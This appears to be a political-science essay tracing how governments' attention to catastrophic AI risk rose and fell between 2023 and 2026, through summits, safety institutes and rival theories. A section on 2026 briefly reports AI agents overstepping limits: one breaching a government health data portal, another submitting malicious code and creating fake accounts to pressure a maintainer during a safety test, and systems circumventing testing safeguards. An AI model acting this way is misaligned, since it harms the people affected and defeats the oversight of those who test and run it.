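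The United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned other governments against burdening American companies. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Commentators suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to Washington.

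These refusals are weak evidence about governments' attention to catastrophic risk, although they are often cited as the moment when governments turned away from AI safety. The statement contained no commitment on catastrophic risk for either government to reject. The better evidence is that 60 governments and organisations agreed on a long statement about AI without such a commitment.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 continued in the same direction. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed its declaration, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

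| Summit | Signatories of the text | Catastrophic harm or loss of control in the text? | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Refused | Refused | Signed |
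| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The summits attracted more governments as their texts focused less on catastrophic risk. Attention to AI in general rose continuously. By the stricter measure, catastrophic AI risk was on the governmental agenda in May 2024 and had largely left it by February 2025.

### What happened to the institutions

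Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute dropped some of its work on present harms but kept its research on losing control of AI, so the change was less of a retreat than it looked. In July 2025 it launched an international fund for research on alignment.

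The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but it also assesses foreign AI systems, and the department wants it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The network linking these institutes across countries later dropped "safety" from its name too.

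The institutions survived, as Downs and Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but how much of their original purpose survived depended on the government that ran them. This limits the comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission, which had powerful allies in Congress and an industry that wanted it to succeed. Neither AI institute had been running for two years when its government renamed it.

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres had proposed three years earlier, and agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The dialogue first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres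 later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

A standing body is the strongest sign of attention, but these two cover the benefits and risks of AI in general and came largely from a UN process that began before ChatGPT. They therefore don't prove that governments were still worried about catastrophe, though they gave anyone who was worried a permanent place to raise it.

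### Why did the window close?

The departure of key people fits the American case best. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and Vance gave his speech three weeks later. Britain fits less well. Sunak lost the election of July 2024, but Labour, which replaced his government, had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), says the new government concentrated on attracting American investment instead. The change of prime minister can't explain why Labour retreated from its own promise.

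Trump's return does not explain everything about the Paris summit either. In December 2024, seven weeks before the inauguration, Leicht (2024) complained in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that interfering with safety efforts seemed to have become a central priority for the French government. France had its own AI companies to protect and wanted to attract investment. Because the summits rotate between hosts, France had a large say in the subject, as Britain had in 2023.

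The fading of ChatGPT's release as a focusing event probably mattered too. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and the models that followed had caused no disaster. Expert testimony had been the nearest thing to an indicator in 2023, and it becomes less persuasive if nothing visible happens for two years.

The thresholds are a fair but inconclusive test of whether solutions were available. At Seoul, ministers gave themselves nine months to define the thresholds, and the Paris statement didn't define them, as Kingdon would predict for a problem without a worked-out solution. But the task was hard both technically and politically, and a willing host might have settled for a rough answer. The missed deadline therefore doesn't show whether the cause was the lack of a solution or the politics.

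Kingdon's other two reasons have less support. The Trump administration thought the danger exaggerated and the proposed remedies harmful, but it did not say that governments had already solved the problem. Advocates also kept trying after defeats. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models and made them liable for some harms. A year later he signed a narrower law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

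These causes all acted within nine months, and four summits are too few to tell how much each contributed. Downs's third stage describes the combination quite well, since governments had by then considered what they might lose by being cautious. Wilkinson and colleagues say that industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth moved even the EU from safety towards "competitiveness".

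### Did advocates ask for too much?

Leicht, who worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, partly blamed advocates. Looking back over two years, he concluded that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". SB 1047 had failed and left an organised opposition behind, and Biden's order was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act, but doing so had used up a lot of political goodwill. Britain was the main exception, because Labour seemed to be keeping most of Sunak's commitments.

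He thought advocates had made two mistakes. They had tried to regulate technologies that did not exist yet, such as models that could carry out large cyberattacks or escape their users. To justify strict rules they had to describe frightening scenarios, which busy officials remembered without the caveats. Some officials became more alarmed about AI-designed pathogens than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when later tests suggested that the danger at the time was limited. Such rules also create paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefits are in the future and hard to see.

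Their second mistake, in his view, was political. In Europe they ended up allied with a broad coalition trying to save the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill as an attempt to slow the use of AI. Some civil society groups also thought strict testing requirements would favor the biggest companies.

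Leicht would have preferred advocates to concentrate on the safety institutes, which had built up expertise, met little resistance and mostly stayed out of party politics. Their recommendations would carry weight when "the next policy windows open". Medium-sized harms would probably raise awareness of the risk anyway.

His essay was more about legislation than diplomacy, but several of its forecasts can now be tested. He was right about Biden's order but only half right about the institutes, because the American one was vulnerable even though its founders had avoided most of the mistakes he describes. He also expected the opposition to be more effective the second time. The California law of 2025 counts against that, although its supporters had reduced their demands, much as he would have advised.

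The main difficulty is that nobody in 2023 could have known whether another window would come. Leicht concedes that going "all in" would have been right for anyone who thought this was the only chance, and that his argument is weaker if AI's capabilities might jump without warning. Zahariadis's study of British Rail, which had six windows before privatisation, supports patience, but the dangers of rail privatisation didn't grow while its supporters waited, as those of AI might.

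### A warning with little public behind it

Downs's cycle begins with an alarmed public, which catastrophic AI risk probably never had. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even around the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots.

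In several polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and this figure held steady. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can be concerned about something and still rarely think about it, and politicians can safely ignore that kind of concern for a long time.

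Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them most. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

These results deserve some caution. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilise the public, and their explanations draw mainly on earlier psychology research. A simple random sample of 1,063 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but for a demographic group of 100 it is about ten, so the ranking within small groups is less certain. The test also measured what might make ordinary people act, whereas the 2023 extinction statement needed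 to persuade only a few officials and was well suited to doing so.

Still, the low public interest helps explain why attention fell so easily. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. Catastrophic AI risk reached diplomacy through a handful of leaders, advisers and company heads. When some of them lost office or changed their priorities, few voters complained. Downs's cycle, if it fits the issue at all, describes governments' interest better than the public's.

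### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues described international AI governance as deadlocked because the United States had no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty and China could not accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Diplomats were still largely unaware of what AI might mean for their work. Wilkinson and colleagues expected the level of attention to change within 24 months, and it changed in about six.

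The first reason was a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that the government learned of the breach only in September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

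In July an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted.

Insiders also spoke up again. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. In September several company leaders called for a slowdown, though The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead.

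On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (website of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It says that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

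Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the start. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The incidents of 2026 were more closely related to catastrophic AI risk than ChatGPT, the earlier focusing event. They came before the appeal, the signatories cited such behaviour as a reason for it, and they involved a loss of control over AI. An agent breaking into a government website is easier to connect to catastrophe than a popular chatbot was in 2023, though it is still far from extinction. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was among the first to sign. That is consistent with the Medicare breach having influenced him, but the appeal doesn't mention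 the breach, and his government had other reasons to join a group of allies.

The wording also differs from that of 2023. The signatories write about human "direction, oversight and control" and do not use the words "catastrophic" or "extinction". The appeal still counts as attention to catastrophic AI risk, but it relies on events that voters can picture, an approach Trippenbach and colleagues would probably support.

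### Who was willing to act?

The American position had changed less than the problem had. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported that Trump played down the risk in mid-September and Guterres responded with a warning. That month Trump also brought company executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times. At talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

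Yet the two governments agreed on some narrow points. Their first talks about AI guardrails, in Beijing in May, had ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the November meeting, the US treasury secretary said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The military agreement is closer to the subject of the autonomous weapons talks, but the incident channel is more relevant to catastrophic risk because a government could use it to report a system that had escaped control.

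Emmanuel Macron, whose government had hosted the broad summit of 2025, now took up the narrower subject. On 9 November he gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online. Six countries and ten companies initially signed the resulting Paris Call, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. The French safety group CeSIA called the text weak because it set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

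Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. That is still fewer governments than signed at Bletchley, but France had returned to the subject. Macron had been president throughout, so a change of president can't explain this.

On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risk, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Mottley said participants had urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on baselines for such models and ways to check their risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation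 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

This was ambitious, but the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters beforehand that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements. The summit's formal appeal, as allAfrica quotes it, was only to "begin discussions". Developing countries also wanted the meeting to bring them money, computing power and models that work safely in their own languages. Mottley wanted small states to have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency.

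Gill also said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017. Digital Watch counted 39 speeches mentioning AI in 2023. The two counts may use different methods, but the growth is too large for that alone to explain it. This is strong evidence of growing attention to AI in general, but Gill's figure doesn't separate leaders worried about losing control of AI from those worried about jobs, false information or falling behind.

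In 2026, the strongest international signs of lasting attention to catastrophic risk were still non-binding texts signed by some governments, but the proposals had become more demanding. At Bletchley, South Korea's science minister had called for a UN organisation on AI, and the idea was not taken up. Three years later, more than 30 governments were asking the UN's members to explore a similar institution.

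### One long window, a second one or many?

There is strong evidence that the window that opened in 2023 later closed. In February 2025 and February 2026, dozens of governments met specifically to discuss AI, with leaders present and a joint text to write, and they left catastrophic risk out. Specialists who had worked on the subject all along might still see a single window that never quite shut, since the institutes kept testing models, an international team of scientists published further safety reports, and the proposals of 2026 closely resemble those of 2023.

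A second window is the better description. It had its own cause, the agent incidents, and different political sponsors. The diplomatic calendar is an unlikely cause, because the regular summits of 2025 and 2026 passed without much effect, whereas leaders arranged the meetings in Paris and Bridgetown specially. The General Assembly gave Norway and Finland a convenient date, but it meets every September, so it doesn't explain why the window opened when it did.

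Downs would expect occasional revivals, so the second window might also be one of a series, though two cases can't establish a pattern. His broader forecast has fit events so far, since attention fell from its peak but didn't return to the near-silence before 2023.

The forecast about institutions has also been fairly accurate. One of the best-documented incidents of 2026 took place in a test by an institute that Britain had created because of the first window. The organisers of Bridgetown invited the heads of such institutes and members of the UN panel. Testing before release, which governments had accepted as a voluntary measure in 2023, became the first demand of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. This doesn't show that the institutions caused the second window, since the agents would have misbehaved without them and most of the cases came from the companies' own disclosures. But officials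 in 2026 started with testers and procedures that did not exist in early 2023.

Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close apply to the second window as much as the first. Guterres, its most prominent advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before his own deadline. Most of the known incidents did little harm and could soon seem routine. Governments may decide that a non-binding framework has dealt with the matter, and the most important government has rejected global regulation altogether.

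Some plans for 2027 could keep the subject on governments' agendas. Norway will make the safety of the most advanced models its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy that year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in the same year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). But if scheduled meetings could not hold governments' attention in 2025, the 2027 meetings may easily turn to other subjects.

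### Does progress have to wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think a severe crisis may be necessary for rapid progress. They imagine financial markets freezing because of linked AI failures, autonomous weapons provoking a deadly response, or a model turning out not to be under human control. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one government to block them. They are not hoping for a crisis, and they point out that past crises have often led to governance of some kind, but not reliably to good governance.

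Their examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Both support Kingdon's view that solutions usually exist before a policy window opens. Governments adopted conventions on early warning of nuclear accidents and on emergency assistance only five months after Chernobyl. Negotiators could start from guidelines on both subjects that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. After the financial crisis, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board by strengthening a forum that had existed since 1999.

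COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than Chernobyl, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left an important part of it for later talks. The size of a shock alone evidently doesn't decide how fast governments agree. An uncontroversial draft and few disputes about money also help, and negotiations on AI may have neither.

The events of 2026 partly support Wilkinson and colleagues' argument. Minor incidents brought leaders back to the subject, so attention did not require a catastrophe. Governments did not adopt binding rules, which fits the claim that they need a stronger push to do so. However, the claim is hard to refute because its supporters can always say that the crisis was too small. A binding agreement between the United States and China without a prior disaster would be clear evidence against it.

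Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare early by drafting treaties they could adopt quickly, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving the AI institutes a formal role in emergencies. They also recommend ways to shut models down, better exchange of information with companies, and private channels between rival governments. Like the engineers' scheme in the invented dam example, this work would be useful mainly once a crisis came.

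Leicht would agree about strengthening institutions but would be warier of drafting strict rules too soon, because that could give opponents time to organise. Trippenbach and colleagues would rather build public demand by appealing to worries about jobs and children. Their approach might give politicians a lasting reason to care about AI, but a government could respond by protecting workers and teenagers without addressing the risk of losing control of the most powerful systems.

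Some of the preparation had begun by December 2026. The incident channel between the United States and China resembles the private channel that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, and the Paris Call provides for shared alerts among its signatories. No government had put forward a draft treaty on the most advanced models for others to sign after a disaster.

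## Does the model explain the timing better than its rivals do?

Almost any success can be retold afterwards as three streams meeting. If Barack Obama had hosted an international summit on AI safety at the end of 2016, a researcher could easily have cited AlphaGo's victory that March as the focusing event, the White House workshops that had softened officials up, the four ready-to-fund research topics Nick Bostrom had offered, and the president's discussion of general AI in a magazine interview. All of these things happened, but the summit didn't. Since they are equally consistent with a summit and with no summit, they can't explain either outcome.

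Different writers can also find different windows in the same events. *New Global Governance Window*, an essay on social policy, uses Kingdon's model to argue that the "AI moment" gives developing countries a unique chance to gain a place in global AI rulemaking. That may be true, but the problem, the solution and the advocates all differ from those at Bletchley.

Successes are poor evidence for the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers who study a success find all three streams ready 95% of the time if the model is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong, because the categories are broad. A reader who gave the model a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 51% after one such study. Now suppose that at least one stream is missing in 90% of failures if the model is right, but in only 40% if it is wrong. A single failure with a missing stream should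 move the same reader from 50% to 69%, as much as fifteen successes would. The near misses before 2023 are therefore better evidence than Bletchley, although anyone who sorts them into streams today already knows how they ended.

### Shared words, different definitions

Reviews of research on Kingdon's model suggest that this problem is common. Michael Jones and colleagues (2016) began with 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited the model and found 311 that applied it. Cairney and Jones (2016) report in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that 88% of the 311 were qualitative, about a third discussed all five of the model's main concepts, and only 39 stated clear hypotheses. DeLeo and colleagues quote the review's criticism that analysts use the same vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts".

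Under Jakobsson's definition, a policy window exists only if advocates use it, whereas under Kingdon's, a window can close unused. Two researchers who applied different definitions to the same failed campaign could therefore disagree about whether there had been a window at all.

Cairney and Jones also read 41 studies closely, most of them from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the model's main developers, compiled to illustrate its use. Only three tested hypotheses, and they tested different ones. One of these used Canadian data and found that routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, are far more common than random ones. Only one of the 41, Lipson's study of peacekeeping, was about the UN. The reviewers partly attribute the model's popularity to its low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book and produce a publishable case study. Cairney (2018),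 in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, calls the approach one of the field's biggest successes but thinks this success rests on "shaky foundations".

The model's supporters have responded. DeLeo and colleagues describe an international network of researchers who now test shared hypotheses in different countries. Of the 334 applications they found from 2014 to 2022, 73 (22%) used the model alongside other theories. In the earlier review, 83 of 311 (27%) compared it or combined it with another approach. The two reviews may have counted slightly differently, but there is no sign that researchers now compare the model with its rivals more often.

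Shared hypotheses make the model easier to refute. Herweg and colleagues' version would be less credible if governments often adopted proposals that failed Kingdon's tests, or if issues rose on the agenda with no entrepreneur behind them. Neither happened at Bletchley, which mildly supports the model. More studies of failure would help, and they are possible, since two of the 41 studies describe streams that did not join, in Burkina Faso and in India.

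### A problem with the garbage can

Kingdon took the idea of separate streams from Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can theory, which describes organisations in which people drift in and out of decisions. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the theory's 1972 computer simulation and found that its decision-makers move in lockstep. They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible.

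The lockstep is not very surprising, because every decision-maker in the simulation puts energy into whichever open choice is closest to completion, so those with the same choices available will tend to pick the same one. This may also explain the simulation's best-known result, that an organisation can make most of its decisions while leaving most of its problems unsolved. That may happen because everyone crowds onto the same few choices, rather than because independent streams fail to coincide.

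In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2001) replied that his critics' proposed rescue of the work was alien to its spirit, and described them as closer to "unproductive tribal warfare" than to an exchange between approaches. That is a fair argument about what kind of theory political science needs, but it doesn't fix the problems in the simulation.

Kingdon's model is weakened less than the original theory because he relied on interviews and gave a central role to entrepreneurs, whom the simulation leaves out. But the simulation does not prove that separate streams produce long waits before they suddenly meet. That claim needs evidence from real governments.

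### One company in three streams

For AI, the claim that the streams are separate looks weak, because in six months OpenAI supplied the alarming product, helped to write a solution and lobbied two governments. It released ChatGPT, and its employees were among those who later proposed testing models for extreme risks. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress about the risks of rapid AI development, according to a timeline in The Republic of Agora (2024). The trade publication Verdict reported that he called for regulation to prevent AI from causing "significant harm to the world". By the end of the month he had also met Sunak and signed the statement on extinction.

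Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat ChatGPT as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three and argue that these companies exert influence within and across all four, mainly in their own interest. Their later paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), gives the companies that name because they are active in every stream, at every stage of policymaking and in many policy areas at once. The label is an ideal type that real companies only approximate.

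In the National University of Singapore article *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, Taeihagh says he had expected more clashes between these companies and governments, but the popularity of generative AI has moved them towards "symbiosis". He adds that public backlash can still stop the companies from getting their way.

It is less clear how much this overlap damages Kingdon's account of timing. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, suggest defining each stream by the people in it. In their scheme, expert communities describe problems, "instrument constituencies" promote particular tools whatever the problem is, and coalitions fight over which policy to adopt. Researchers can then measure how far the groups overlap in each case. Robinson and Eller measured this for violence prevention in Texas schools, and their survey showed the same people taking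 part in the problem and policy streams.

A study of the AI case would probably give a similar result, though not for everyone involved. The Center for AI Safety mostly described a problem, a role some researchers call "problem broker". The testing paper came from a group that resembles an instrument constituency, but most of its members worked for the companies whose products had caused the alarm.

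However, two streams can follow different schedules even when the same people work in both, and Kingdon's explanation of timing depends more on separate schedules than on separate people. OpenAI chose when to release ChatGPT, but not when Sunak became prime minister, when Britain left the EU, or when Japan's turn came to chair the G7. The problem and policy streams moved together in 2023, while much of the politics stream had its own schedule.

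In the earlier example of the dams, the three streams coincided once in 200 ordinary months. They coincide more often if two of them move together. Suppose that the engineers can raise the alarm themselves and do so only when their scheme is ready. The 10% of months with a recognised problem now all have a solution too, and a minister is willing in a quarter of them, so the three streams coincide in 2.5% of months, or once in 40. The wait is a fifth as long, so less of the timing has to be put down to luck.

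The model can still claim that a government needs a problem it recognises, a proposal it can use and a politician who will act, whoever supplies them. OpenAI was present in every stream, but licensing was still not adopted, which suggests that these requirements are real. Cairney and Zahariadis also point out that Kingdon separated the streams for analysis, partly to describe an American division of labour in which presidents raised problems and the bureaucracy worked up options. On this reading, the streams are categories for organising a search for causes.

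The model is useful as a checklist, but that is a weaker theory than the one Kingdon began with. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that researchers who confuse a metaphor with a model find it harder to develop theories they can test. An observer can at most use a checklist to see what is still missing, not to predict how long an issue will wait.

### A change of image and venue

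Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium is the closest rival. Politicians can't attend to everything, so they leave most policies to specialists who share a settled view of the subject, and those policies change little. Occasionally people come to see the subject differently, and it moves to a venue less committed to the old view. Change can then be fast and large.

On this account, governments had a settled image of AI as a source of growth, which Schiff found in American documents. In 2023 a second image, of AI as a danger to humanity, became respectable, and the subject moved from technology ministries to heads of government and a new summit.

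The theory differs from Kingdon's on softening up. Cairney and Jones explain that Kingdon thought an idea usually needs years of amendment before officials accept it, whereas Baumgartner and Jones think a new venue may accept a radical one without much preparation. Researchers first discussed the testing paper in February 2023, and Britain and the United States announced testing institutes nine months later. This looks too quick for Kingdon's model. But his supporters could answer that, even if the tests were new, advocates had been briefing officials about the risk since at least 2015, and Britain modelled its taskforce on the one it had used for vaccines.

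The G7 is better evidence for punctuated equilibrium, because it fitted ChatGPT into its existing work on AI and left out the risk of extinction. The meeting that took up catastrophic risk had not been held before.

### Declaring a threat to humanity

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the founders of securitisation theory, argued in 1998 that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as an existential threat that calls for extraordinary measures and the relevant audience accepts this. They did not see security as an objective condition. On this account, scientists and company heads declared the threat in 2023, and Sunak and Guterres repeated it with the authority of their offices.

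The language fits securitisation theory very well, but governments did not take extraordinary measures. They agreed on a report, further meetings and voluntary tests. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* separates a vocabulary of threats, which names adversaries and justifies exceptional steps, from a vocabulary of risks, which leads to prevention through ordinary regulation. The Bletchley Declaration mostly uses the vocabulary of risks. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the EU and China and also concludes that securitisation explains how AI got onto the security agenda better than it explains what governments then did.

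The audience is another difficulty for the theory. Leaders signed a text that mentioned catastrophe, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. The theory can accommodate this if the audience that mattered was a few dozen officials. But researchers would have to decide who the audience was before looking at the result, or the theory becomes as flexible as Kingdon's.

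Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which compares the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI from 2014. He uses the term "macrosecuritization" for the process of treating humanity as the thing to be protected. No world authority can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide the outcome between them. They may cooperate if they fear the threat more than each other, but the attempt fails if each puts national security first.

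Sears says three things influence which of these happens: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups pressing each view are, and what leaders believe. He died in March 2023, before that year's warnings and summits, so he can't have fitted his theory to them. His theory gives little reason to expect extraordinary action during a growing rivalry between the United States and China, and no such action had occurred by December 2026. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it isn't binding, so it hardly counts as the kind of success he had in mind.

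Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, regard Sears's earlier work as one of the first systematic attempts to think about security and existential risk together. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, describe existing explanations of these failures as disparate and ad hoc, and attribute this partly to neglect of unsuccessful cases. Research on multiple streams has the same weakness. Uchaev and Kvartalnov instead examine how talk of existential threats changes people's sense of time by implying that humanity's time may be finite.

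*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum post, applies Sears's argument to *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The post argues that describing AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous rivalry that the essay claims only to report. If so, some warnings about powerful AI make international agreement less likely and should not count as softening up.

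### Advocates of a norm, and networks of experts

In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how new international norms spread. Committed advocates, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states that some behaviour is right. Once enough states have adopted the norm, others follow quickly because they want to belong, and eventually few people question it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm.

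The norm here would be that developers should test dangerous models before releasing them. On this account, advocates won over the first governments in 2023, but rapid spread begins only once about a third of states have adopted the norm, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members. Bletchley had 28 countries (15%), and 32 states (17%) had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal by November 2026, so the theory gives no reason to expect rapid spread yet.

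Norms and agendas can also diverge, since testing could become normal practice even as leaders stop discussing it. A norm researcher would call that progress, while Kingdon's followers would conclude that the policy window had closed. This partly describes 2025, when the institutes kept testing models but summit texts left out catastrophe.

Expert networks are a related explanation. International relations scholars use the term "epistemic community" for a group of specialists whose shared understanding of a problem guides governments, as in oceans policy and climate change. In 2023 prominent AI scientists backed the warning, and a small research community designed the tests.

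Expert agreement is a weak explanation because AI experts disagreed in both 2016 and 2023. A network of like-minded experts with good access to governments may have been enough, but then access explains more than expertise does. The warnings also continued in 2025, when governments paid less attention to them.

### The interests of the strongest states

A realist would look first at what each state gained. The United States had most of the leading companies and wanted them to stay ahead, so it could accept promises those companies were willing to make. China was behind and under American export controls on chips, and it gave up nothing by taking part. This fits Matt Clifford's view that a more confident China might not have signed.

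*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda, considers such theories especially promising for explaining where and how governments regulate AI, and notes that most research had described AI governance without explaining it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects governance to reflect what has to be done "as refracted through" the interests, values and capabilities of powerful states and companies.

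Power explains the lack of binding rules better than it explains why governments took up catastrophic AI risk when they did. The United States imposed export controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and rivalry over AI began even earlier. Neither gave governments a new reason to discuss extinction in the summer of 2023.

### Perhaps AI just got better

The simplest explanation is that the technology improved and governments responded, which seems to require no theory of streams, images or norms. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes AI as catching a few governments' attention a decade ago and preoccupying many after ChatGPT.

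OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, but most governments showed little interest until the public could use ChatGPT. GPT-4 was a real advance in capability, but the G7's leaders saw the same model as Sunak did and drew up a list that did not include catastrophe.

The plain view explains events after 2023 less well. Models were much more capable in February 2025 than at Bletchley, so governments responding to capability should have been more concerned, but their joint text left catastrophe out. A defender could say that governments respond to capabilities only when something visible happens, such as the agent incidents of 2026. That is more accurate, but it is very close to Kingdon's problem stream.

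### Date, host, solutions and duration

The table sets out how each account would explain Bletchley and how long attention should last if the account is right.

| Account | Why 2023? | Why Britain? | Why testing and promises? | How long should attention last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | A product and warnings met a willing leader | Sunak wanted a role | Ready, cheap and quick to approve | Until the event fades or sponsors leave |
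| Punctuated equilibrium | AI's image changed, at no predictable date | A new venue had no old commitments | Little softening up needed | A burst, with institutions left behind |
| Securitisation | Credible people declared a threat | A leader took up the claim | Poorly explained, since exceptional steps should follow | While the audience accepts the threat |
| Norm entrepreneurship | Advocates won their first governments | Advocates had contacts there | It was the norm they promoted | Longer as more states join |
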